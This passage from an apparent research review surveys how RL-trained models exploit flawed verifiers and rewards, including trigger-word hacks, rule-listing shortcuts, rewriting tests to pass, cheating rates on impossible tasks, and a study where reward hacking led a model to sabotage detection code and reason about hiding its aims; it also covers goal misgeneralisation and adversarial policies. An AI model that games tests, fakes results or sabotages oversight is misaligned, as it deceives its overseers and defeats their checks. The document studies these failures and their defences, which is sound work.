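Real training stops before the errors disappear. Gupta and Joshi report that on Python problems with J = 0.3, the trained policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for error-free rewards. They also cite an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, when J was 0.4, so the formula doesn't capture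 everything about the model being trained.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A verifier with a higher J can be much more dangerous if its errors follow a pattern. For example, a bug might make a verifier accept every answer that contains the word "python", while it judges all other answers correctly. If 10% of a policy's answers contain the word, and a fifth of these are right compared with half of the others, the verifier accepts 15% of wrong answers and its J is 0.85. But an answer with "python" always earns 1, while other answers earn 0.5 on average. Training therefore favours answers with "python", and if the policy switches to them completely, its accuracy falls from 47% to 20%.

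Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors like this one on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They added one kind of error at a time to the exact verifier and trained two language models. The table gives the share of correct answers on new sums:

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
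| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the trigger word was "Certainly", both policies opened with it and then mostly did the sum properly. When it was "python", they wrote code and, because nothing ran it, made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic. Both behaviors earned full reward.

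Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the true advantage of all answers that contain a trigger. They call the result the trigger's conditional advantage. If two of four answers to a question are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 after scaling and the wrong ones −1. A word that appears in both right answers and one wrong answer then has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. A word that appears in one right answer and both wrong ones has a conditional advantage of about −0.33.

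They then trained OLMo 3 7B many times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Accepted phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
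| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases correlated with right answers become more common as right answers do, and accuracy stalls once every answer earns full reward. A phrase correlated with wrong answers is disastrous if it is common at the start of training. For example, "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was less common, and training on the correct rewards removed it before the policy could exploit it.

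This makes the initial error rate a poor guide. In another test, the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the right one. When the researchers made it accept near misses on only one side, it accepted fewer wrong answers, but the resulting policies were worse, apparently because the reward now pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The starting model also matters. One that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the bug involving that word had no effect. The bug also did little harm when it worked only half the time.

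Systematic false negatives were mostly harmless, even in an extreme case. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic.

Gupta and Joshi also conclude from 58 studies of verifiers, including this one, that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They distinguish patterned errors that a policy can't exploit for reward, such as mistakes in the answer key. In one study they cite, replacing correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of errors rose, rather than collapsing.

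### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a loophole that comes from a reasonable-looking way of checking answers. Each task describes some trains and their directions, and the model has to find a rule that explains which ones go east. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

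The usual verifier applies the model's answer to the trains in the task and checks whether it gives the right directions. It can't require one particular wording, because many rules are logically equivalent. But it also accepts "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which only repeats the question.

Helff and colleagues' stricter verifier renames the trains and cars before applying the answer. The train with the red car might become t1. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is still called train0. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the usual check but failed the stricter one.

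They gave 1,000 tasks to models from several families:

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Shortcuts | Success on hardest 250 tasks, stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Presumed | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | Presumed | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Yes | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | Yes | 0 | 2% |
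| OLMo 3 7B | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | No | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4.5 | Presumed not | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 0 | 1% |

None of the eight models without RLVR took a shortcut, including five not in the table. Some shortcuts were disguised. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a general rule, but its condition listed individual cars.

This comparison can't show that RLVR caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and the model families differ in much besides their rewards. Two models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts, and reasoning effort made a large difference within a single model. The three Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues list as trained on a judge's rewards, also produced valid syntax only about half the time. OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 are a closer comparison because they had the same set-up, except that OLMo 3.1 had more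 RLVR. OLMo 3.1 took 13 shortcuts, and OLMo 3 took none.

The stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier as its reward and the other with a stricter verifier. Nothing else differed. In the first copy, the reward kept rising after step 250, but the score under the stricter verifier levelled off. By the end, the two differed by about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. In this experiment, the looser verifier caused the shortcuts, and a stricter written rule was enough to prevent them.

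### Leaky tests that did little damage

Unit tests for code have loopholes too, because a few tests can't cover every input. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a widely used collection. One group of runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per problem, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang specified the main analysis before collecting the data.

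The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new problems, however, policies trained with more tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained with the original tests, and Zhang's statistical upper limit for the gap was 0.75 points. The average effect was also small in two other model families.

Some of the extra reward did go to bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and judged about 48% of them, after weighting, to be genuinely wrong. But such programs didn't become more common during training, and the starting model already produced the same wrong outputs. The policy seems to have been rewarded for mistakes it already made, without learning to make more. Zhang trained small models for only 400 steps, so larger models or longer training could give a different result.

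### One trick that works on every problem

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a policy can cheat in the same way on every problem. The task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). The policy receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can rewrite both. It can solve the problem, change the target to an easier one, or make the test always pass. The reward is 1 if the test passes. A separate program, which the policy can't change, checks the answer against the original problem.

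Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the real task. In a second experiment, they showed those six models 15,599 worked examples by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the test, as developers commonly do, so the set included some in which o4-mini cheated. There were fewer than 200 of these, or 1.2% of the set.

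All six models almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. Two Qwen models learned to cheat within 100 steps, and both cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1 8B almost never did. Some smaller models also did not learn to cheat at first, but did when a higher proportion of the examples showed cheating. After 2,000 examples, 5% of which showed cheating, Llama 3.2 3B cheated about 80% of the time.

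The examples affected how the models cheated as well as how often. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's examples, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and it always changed the target instead.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose that whether a model learns to exploit a verifier depends on how many problems the verifier accepts the same wrong answer on. A language model uses one set of parameters for every problem, so a reward on one problem changes its answers to others. If a model tends to give the same wrong answer to 64 problems and the verifier accepts it on only one, that problem makes the answer more likely while the other 63 make it less likely. If the verifier accepts it on all 64, they all make it more likely.

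In the simplest version of their model, the other problems make a wrong answer more common when the share of them that accepts it is larger than the policy's overall pass rate. A wrong answer that half the problems accept would become more common while the policy passes 40% of the time, and less common once it passes 60%.

To test the idea, Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer, a kind of neural network, on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per problem, so the verifier's error rate never changed. Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem and 16.0% when the same wrong answer worked on all of them. The 16.0% figure varied greatly between runs, and the share ended above its starting level in only half of them. With a higher learning rate, it rose sharply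 in every run. When each problem had its own parameters, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

This hypothesis fits the conflicting results, although Li and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis. Rewriting the test works on every Countdown problem, and the word "python" works on every one of Egashira and colleagues' sums, but Zhang's buggy programs were specific to their tasks, and in the largest group all 55 were different. In the multiplication task, two ways of repairing the verifier removed the same number of errors but led to accuracies up to 38 points apart, so it matters which errors a developer removes first.

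*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction of the errors also matters. The task was to explain why a security rule had allowed or blocked a request by citing the relevant facts, such as the user's role or the type of data. A program could work out exactly which facts mattered. The true reward combined precision (the share of cited facts that mattered) with recall (the share of necessary facts cited).

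They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the true reward and on several degraded versions of it. The starting model scored 0.731 on the true reward:

| Reward used in training | Score on that reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited facts are enough to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

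Neither of the middle two rewards penalises irrelevant facts, so the policy learned to cite too many. One late explanation cited eight facts when three settled the decision. If it included all three, its recall was 1 but its precision was 3/8, which gives a combined score of about 0.55. The last reward failed because the model almost always stated the right decision already. In 137 of the 150 training steps, every answer earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those steps.

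A language model did no harm when it replaced the program that identified which facts an explanation cited. This learned component was safer than two plausible formulas, probably because its task was narrow and the rest of the reward was exact. In repeat runs with other models and settings, the reward for sufficient facts always did some damage, but the amount varied too much to predict.

### How often do frontier models game tests?

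*Reward hacking* in released models is harder to trace to a particular reward, but evaluators can measure how often it happens. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested exploited flawed task specifications, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases how often models do this.

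Developers also test models on problems that have no honest solution, so a model that appears to succeed must have cheated. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's published evaluations, gives these rates for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | Impossible coding problems | Same, told not to cheat | Impossible computer tasks | Same, told not to cheat |
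|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

An instruction not to cheat reduced cheating much more in the newer model. Opus 4.6 cheated more often on computer tasks with the instruction than without it. These rates probably overstate cheating in normal use, where most tasks have an honest solution.

Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 frontier models on tasks that use software tools and are graded by scripts. The models exploited the graders between 0% and 22.3% of the time. Making the graders more robust reduced exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate on the tasks.

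### Finding loopholes before training

A verifier written as code is a program, so developers can test it by fuzzing, which means running it on many unusual inputs to find bugs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated misleading answers and ran each one through a deliberately buggy verifier and a strict one. Any answer that only the buggy verifier accepted pointed to a possible exploit.

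The buggy mathematics verifier took the first number as the final answer and accepted 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and comparing numbers precisely reduced it to zero on these cases. The buggy code verifier accepted programs that only printed the expected output. Checking what the function returned instead cut its false positives from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests removed the rest.

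Ray also tested math-verify, an open-source checker. It accepted 10 of 60 answers that counted as wrong, in each case because the right number appeared in the text without a proper final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of these, but it could read only 76% of all test answers, compared with 90% for math-verify. Closing a loophole can therefore make a verifier reject more right answers.

Audits can also show which problems need better tests. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Problems with more of these programs later gave more undeserved reward (a rank correlation of 0.80). Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test sets removes about half of the undeserved reward. They also recommend filtering worked examples by the true reward, which would have removed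 o4-mini's cheating from the Countdown data.

Arunkumar and colleagues audited each verifier by giving it pairs of explanations and counting how often it preferred the worse one. The verifier that checked only the decision did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, and the one that checked for sufficient facts did so 20.8% of the time. This error rate, whether the verifier scored too high or too low, and a short trial run together predicted the type of failure.

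An audit before training can miss exploits that appear later. One answer is to use an exact but resource-intensive verifier for some of the training. Egashira and colleagues found that using it on every tenth step largely restored accuracy that would otherwise have stalled. They needed an exact check on every second step to prevent the collapse caused by the trigger "python". The policies usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

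Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone can't reveal which wrong answers the verifier accepts. Their method adds correctness labels for some of the accepted answers and uses them to make accepted wrong answers less likely and right answers more likely. In a language-model experiment where the reward had been rising while accuracy fell, the method reversed the fall in accuracy.

### Repairing a written reward with a learned one

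Some goals are hard to protect with better code. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that combine a request with a formal constraint, such as including exactly five numbers. A program can check the constraint but not whether the answer is good. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a released model, met the five-number constraint on one request by replying only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". It had answered the same request with a detailed explanation when there was no constraint.

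Training on the coded check alone made this kind of failure more common. These are averages over five small models or settings, with quality rated from 1 to 10 by another language model:

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Coded check | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Coded check with likelihood bonus | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Earlier researchers dealt with the problem by adding a preference model, or a language model that checks whether the answer does what the user intended. Yoon and colleagues wanted to avoid running another model, so they calculated how likely the starting model would be to write the answer if it saw only the request. An answer earned a bonus if it met at least one constraint and its likelihood fell between those of two reference answers, one that the starting model wrote with the constraint and one without.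 An answer above this range got no bonus, because repetitive text can be very likely without being useful. The bonus preserved quality but reduced the improvement in meeting constraints by more than half.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a fully learned reward to the coded one in Countdown-Code. The learned reward is trained on demonstrations and favors answers that resemble them, much as in adversarial IRL. With the coded reward alone, the policy quickly learned to cheat. With both, it cheated very little and solved almost as many problems as a policy trained on the true reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. The method depends on most demonstrations being honest, and *Right in the Right Way* warns that it won't always prevent reward hacking.

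## How do trained policies behave when inputs and tasks change?

Even a verifier with no loopholes scores only the answers that a policy gives during training. After training, the reward usually plays no role, and the policy responds to new situations with the habits it learned. If two habits earned the same reward in training, the reward did not favor either one.

### What can change after training

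Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five parts. A change in any of them is a distribution shift. These examples show what each could mean for a thermostat and a chatbot:

| What changes | Thermostat | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A power cut leaves the house colder than it ever was in training | Users ask about law, but the training prompts were about mathematics |
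| Observations | The sensor starts reading three degrees too high | The same question arrives in a different layout |
| Dynamics | The new radiators stay hot for an hour | A search tool starts returning older pages |
| How actions are carried out | A worn switch ignores some commands | A filter cuts off every answer at 200 words |
| Reward or task | The occupants now want cooler nights | The user wants a hint instead of the full solution |

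A policy that is no longer training can't respond to the last kind of change unless something in its input changes too.

Robustness to one kind of shift is a poor predictor of robustness to others. Wibowo and colleagues tested three common algorithms in small grids, and their ranking depended on which part of the setup had changed. Each earlier study they examined covered only some of these parts, and none covered observations or how actions are carried out.

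Their definition excludes unfamiliar states that a policy reaches only because training changed its behaviour. In Reacher, for example, the spinning arm gave the reward model inputs unlike its training data, but the arm and the target worked as before.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

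The researchers then moved the coin to random places and tested the agent without further training. It still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains competent in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead.

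The reward was correct because it gave points for reaching the coin, which is what the designers wanted. But a reward that gave 10 points for reaching the right-hand end would have given the same score on every training level, so a policy that heads for the coin and one that just runs right would score equally well. Which policy training produces then depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues compare this to inverse reinforcement learning, where several rewards can explain the same demonstrations. In CoinRun, the developer knows the reward but can't tell from the training scores what the policy has learned.

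A success rate can hide the problem if it isn't compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 levels and 200 million training steps. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have gained the other 3.63 percentage points just by avoiding monsters and lava.

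Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and helps train the policy. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept running right in all 114 attempts that reached it. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high values to the wall. So even when a program computes the reward, the policy learns partly from a trained estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in new situations.

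Agents can learn a substitute goal even when it matches the reward imperfectly. In another game, agents collected keys and earned a reward for each chest they opened. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, half of the keys were useless, but agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

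Sometimes training leaves the intended goal undefined. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this counts as a failure depends on which one the developer intended.

Goal misgeneralisation is easier to detect than reward hacking in one respect. The CoinRun agent scores badly on its training reward once the coin moves, whereas a policy that has hacked its reward still scores well on it. Developers can therefore detect the CoinRun agent's misgeneralisation with the reward they already have, provided they test it on levels where the coin has moved.

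### How much variety is enough?

CoinRun automatically generates levels that differ in layout, enemies and obstacles. The agent learned to handle new layouts by training on these levels, but not new coin positions, because the coin was always in the same place.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. This is a surprisingly weak incentive, because a policy that ignores the coin loses only about 0.1 points out of 10 on average if it still runs into the coin about half the time. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level produced an agent that found coins anywhere.

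Training in a maze required much more variety. The agent's goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers instead placed the cheese randomly within a region around that corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. A small region probably changes little because an agent that goes to the corner still ends up near the cheese. The useful amount of variety therefore depends on how often the substitute goal, in this case reaching the corner, fails, and a developer who hasn't identified the substitute can't easily work that out.

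### New wordings for the same question

Language models trained with an exact answer checker can develop a similar problem with the wording of prompts. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, trained models to answer questions about images, including exam problems, medical scans and documents. Standard RLVR training used one prompt template, and other versions used five. The researchers then tested the models with up to 15 templates that worded the same request differently.

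These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model:

| Training | Training template | New templates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.0 |
| RLVR, one template | 52.2% | 49.2% | −2.9 |
| RLVR, five templates | 51.5% | 50.4% | −1.1 |
| PIRL (the researchers' method) | 52.8% | 52.7% | −0.1 |

RLVR with one template raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, but the gain disappeared when the wording changed. Individual results varied widely. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, the trained model's accuracy fell from 48.1% to 41.4% on the new templates, below the starting model's 42.4% on the same templates.

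Tang and colleagues explain the gap with an argument much like the coin argument. Suppose every training prompt asks for the answer in a box. One policy always uses a box, and another uses whatever format the prompt requests. Both earn full reward in training. If 30% of later prompts ask for a different format and the checker enforces it, the first policy's average reward will be 0.3 lower. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from right answers in the wrong format rather than worse reasoning.

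The usual checker also gives 0 to a right answer in the wrong format, the same score as a wrong answer. PIRL instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the requested format, and −1 if the checker can't find an answer where the prompt asked for it. A trained model adds at most 0.01, depending on how well the response agrees with the correct answer.

PIRL also trains on five templates and uses an adversary to lower the reward by slightly altering the model's internal representation of the instructions. A penalty then discourages the policy from responding differently when the representation is altered. The adversary adds about 25% to training time.

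Most of the measurable improvement may come from using more templates. On the three exam benchmarks, accuracy changed by −2.3 points with one template and −0.6 with five. Adding the new reward to the five templates brought the change to 0.0, and adding the adversary brought it to +0.6. Tang and colleagues treat differences below about 1.5 points as inconclusive, so these results don't show that the reward or the adversary was necessary.

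The problem was smaller in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, where the average drop was 1.3 points with one template, 0.9 with five and 0.5 with PIRL.

A broader test changed images, page layouts and question types as well as wording. Every version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost accuracy. The starting model lost an average of 11.4 points and the policy trained on one template lost 14.8, so most of the policy's loss can't be attributed to RLVR. On the radiology questions, however, the starting model gained 1.4 points while the trained policy lost 12.1. Separate tests of PIRL showed that training against altered instructions didn't make the model robust to altered images, which fits Wibowo and colleagues' warning about treating all shifts alike.

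The study rewarded all its trained policies using a coded check of the answer. A policy trained on a preference model with a single template might develop the same gap, but the study didn't include one.

### RLHF on unfamiliar prompts

Much of the older evidence on learned rewards comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The models started from LLaMA 7B, and GPT-4 judged their answers against reference answers.

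Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on two tasks. In the first, models learned to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion site, and were then tested on news articles. In the second, models learned to follow instructions and were then tested on new kinds of requests, including some with several steps that built on one another. RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and its advantage tended to grow as the inputs became less familiar. But RLHF models gave much less varied answers to the same prompt.

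These results are evidence against the simple claim that learned rewards make language models brittle. They don't show how RLHF compares with training on a specified reward, because no policy in the study was trained on one. The RLHF policy also received more training than the fine-tuned model, since it started from that model and was then trained further using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons in the summarisation task.

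A later experiment gives a less favourable picture. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, in English and Spanish. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm usually used for RLHF, trained against a learned reward model:

| Training method | English | Spanish |
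|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| PPO with a learned reward | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| DAPO | 78.0% | 64.0% |
| Jin and colleagues' best method in English | 78.7% | 66.8% |

PPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning shrank from 11.8 points in English to 2.0 in Spanish, and DAPO's shrank from 16.6 to 0.4. The skills that reinforcement learning added in English mostly did not carry over to Spanish, although neither policy did worse than the fine-tuned model.

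The table doesn't isolate the effect of learned versus specified rewards. DAPO is best known as an algorithm for RLVR, but Jin and colleagues don't state which reward they used with it, and the algorithms also differ in other ways. Each result comes from one training run.

Theory is of little help with this kind of change. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on RLHF's generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data. The proof assumes that the reward model is linear and that the training data cover the relevant features. In CoinRun, the problem was that the training data lacked this coverage.

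### From cheating on code to wider misbehaviour

A policy that learns to exploit a reward on one task may also behave worse on others. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in prompts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because the model could cheat on them. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so the tests appeared to pass.

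The model learned to cheat, and its scores on tests of other misbehaviour worsened at about the same time. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. About half of its responses to questions about its goals included reasoning about hiding its real aims. The training had not rewarded either behaviour.

Standard RLHF safety training fixed only part of this. The model behaved well on tests that resembled the chat prompts used in that training, but remained misaligned on some tasks where it acted as an agent. The learned reward improved behaviour in the situations it covered but did not change it elsewhere, much as RLVR with one template improved answers mainly for that template.

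Three changes worked better. Preventing the cheating and using more varied prompts in safety training each prevented the wider misbehaviour. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks. The same cheating therefore generalised differently depending on how the prompt described it, which the reward alone can't explain.

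The researchers taught the model about cheating and used tasks with known loopholes, so these rates don't show how often ordinary training has this effect. Comparable evidence for learned rewards is scarce. An experiment could compare the two kinds of reward by letting one policy exploit a preference model and another exploit a coded test, then checking both for sabotage and deception in the same way.

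### Different rewards, same shift

No published experiment with language models appears to change only the source of the reward and then measure how much each policy's performance drops under the same shift. CoinRun would be a good setting for such a test, with one agent trained on the coin reward and another on a preference model fitted to comparisons from the same levels. If the coin were always next to the wall, the preference model might learn to reward reaching the wall. Even if it correctly rewarded getting the coin, the policy could still learn to go to the wall. Adding comparisons from levels with the coin elsewhere could remove the ambiguity from the preference model's training data.

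*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) reports a similar experiment in the cheese maze. One agent trained on the environment's reward for 75 million steps. Another switched to a learned reward for the last third of its training. Both trained only in mazes with the cheese near the upper right corner.

To build the learned reward, the researchers showed GPT-4 some of the agent's attempts and asked how training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from the cheese's location. The researchers then recorded 158 attempts in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of them, and fitted a reward model to its choices.

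They repeated the experiment with ten sizes of the region in which the cheese could appear during training. The agent with the learned reward did better on fully random mazes for seven sizes and about equally well for the other three. The learned reward didn't help when the region was a single square, because going to the corner and going to the cheese were then the same thing, so a reward that penalises going to the wrong place had nothing to correct.

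A learned reward can therefore produce a more robust policy than a correct specified one. But the learned reward contained information from mazes with randomly placed cheese, and the agent trained on the specified reward received none of that information. Training on the specified reward in those mazes might have worked just as well. Nait El Barj and Sautory deliberately excluded this option because they were interested in cases where developers can't change the training environment or can't compute the true reward in a new one.

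The drawer-opening experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closer to holding everything else equal, because their policies differed only in the reward before they moved from simulation to a physical robot. Training on the learned reward raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 percentage points in simulation and 15.9 on the robot. The learned reward's mistake persisted on the robot, but the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that the move made it worse.

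## Does the source of the reward affect how easily an adversary can defeat a policy?

Most published attacks on finished policies target policies trained on exact rewards, such as winning or losing a game, and these attacks have beaten even very strong policies. An exact reward therefore doesn't make a policy robust. It is harder to say whether a learned reward makes a policy easier to defeat, because few researchers have attacked both kinds of policy in the same way.

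### Small changes to the input

Suppose a policy plays a video game from an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and goes left if the total is positive and right if it is negative. A change of 0.01 to every pixel is almost invisible. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out and move the total by about 0.01. An adversary who knows the weights can choose every change to push the total in the same direction, which moves it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, a hundred times as far.

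Attackers can calculate which small changes to a neural network's input affect its output most. Attacks that use such changes work on policies for many games, whichever algorithm trained them. The attacker doesn't always need to know the network's weights. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) describes an attack that needs only limited access to a policy to steer it towards behaviour the attacker has chosen.

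A common defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data. It can protect a policy against some changes to its inputs but not others. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) found that policies are sensitive to many kinds of change besides the worst-case ones, and that ordinary training produced more robust policies than leading adversarial training methods.

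*Adversarial Attacks Against Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to comparing reward sources directly, and it also uses altered inputs. It reports that ordinary reinforcement learning policies were more robust than both policies from IRL and policies that imitated demonstrations directly. The IRL result suggests that learned rewards make policies easier to attack, but the imitation policies were also less robust, and they were trained without a learned reward. Another possible cause is that both weaker groups learned from demonstrations, which may cover fewer situations than an agent meets when it explores for itself.

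There is little other evidence on this point. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that there has been limited systematic comparison of direct imitation with adversarial imitation, which trains a policy against a learned discriminator.

### Opponents that win by falling over

An attacker usually can't edit what a robot's sensors report, but can change what the robot sees by moving in front of it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with pairs of simulated robots competing in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. In one game, a humanoid runner had to cross a finish line and a blocker had to stop it.

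The victims were existing policies that had trained against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. Their reward depended on who won, plus a more frequent reward early in training. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent, called an adversarial policy, against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning.

In the running game, the adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. To check that the sight of the adversary caused this, the researchers gave some runners a fixed, false reading of their opponent's position:

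| Blocker | Wins against a normal runner | Wins against a runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Being able to see helped the runner against a normal opponent but caused it to fail against the adversary. Blockers that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to cause the failure. The adversary had found particular positions that disrupted the runner's behaviour.

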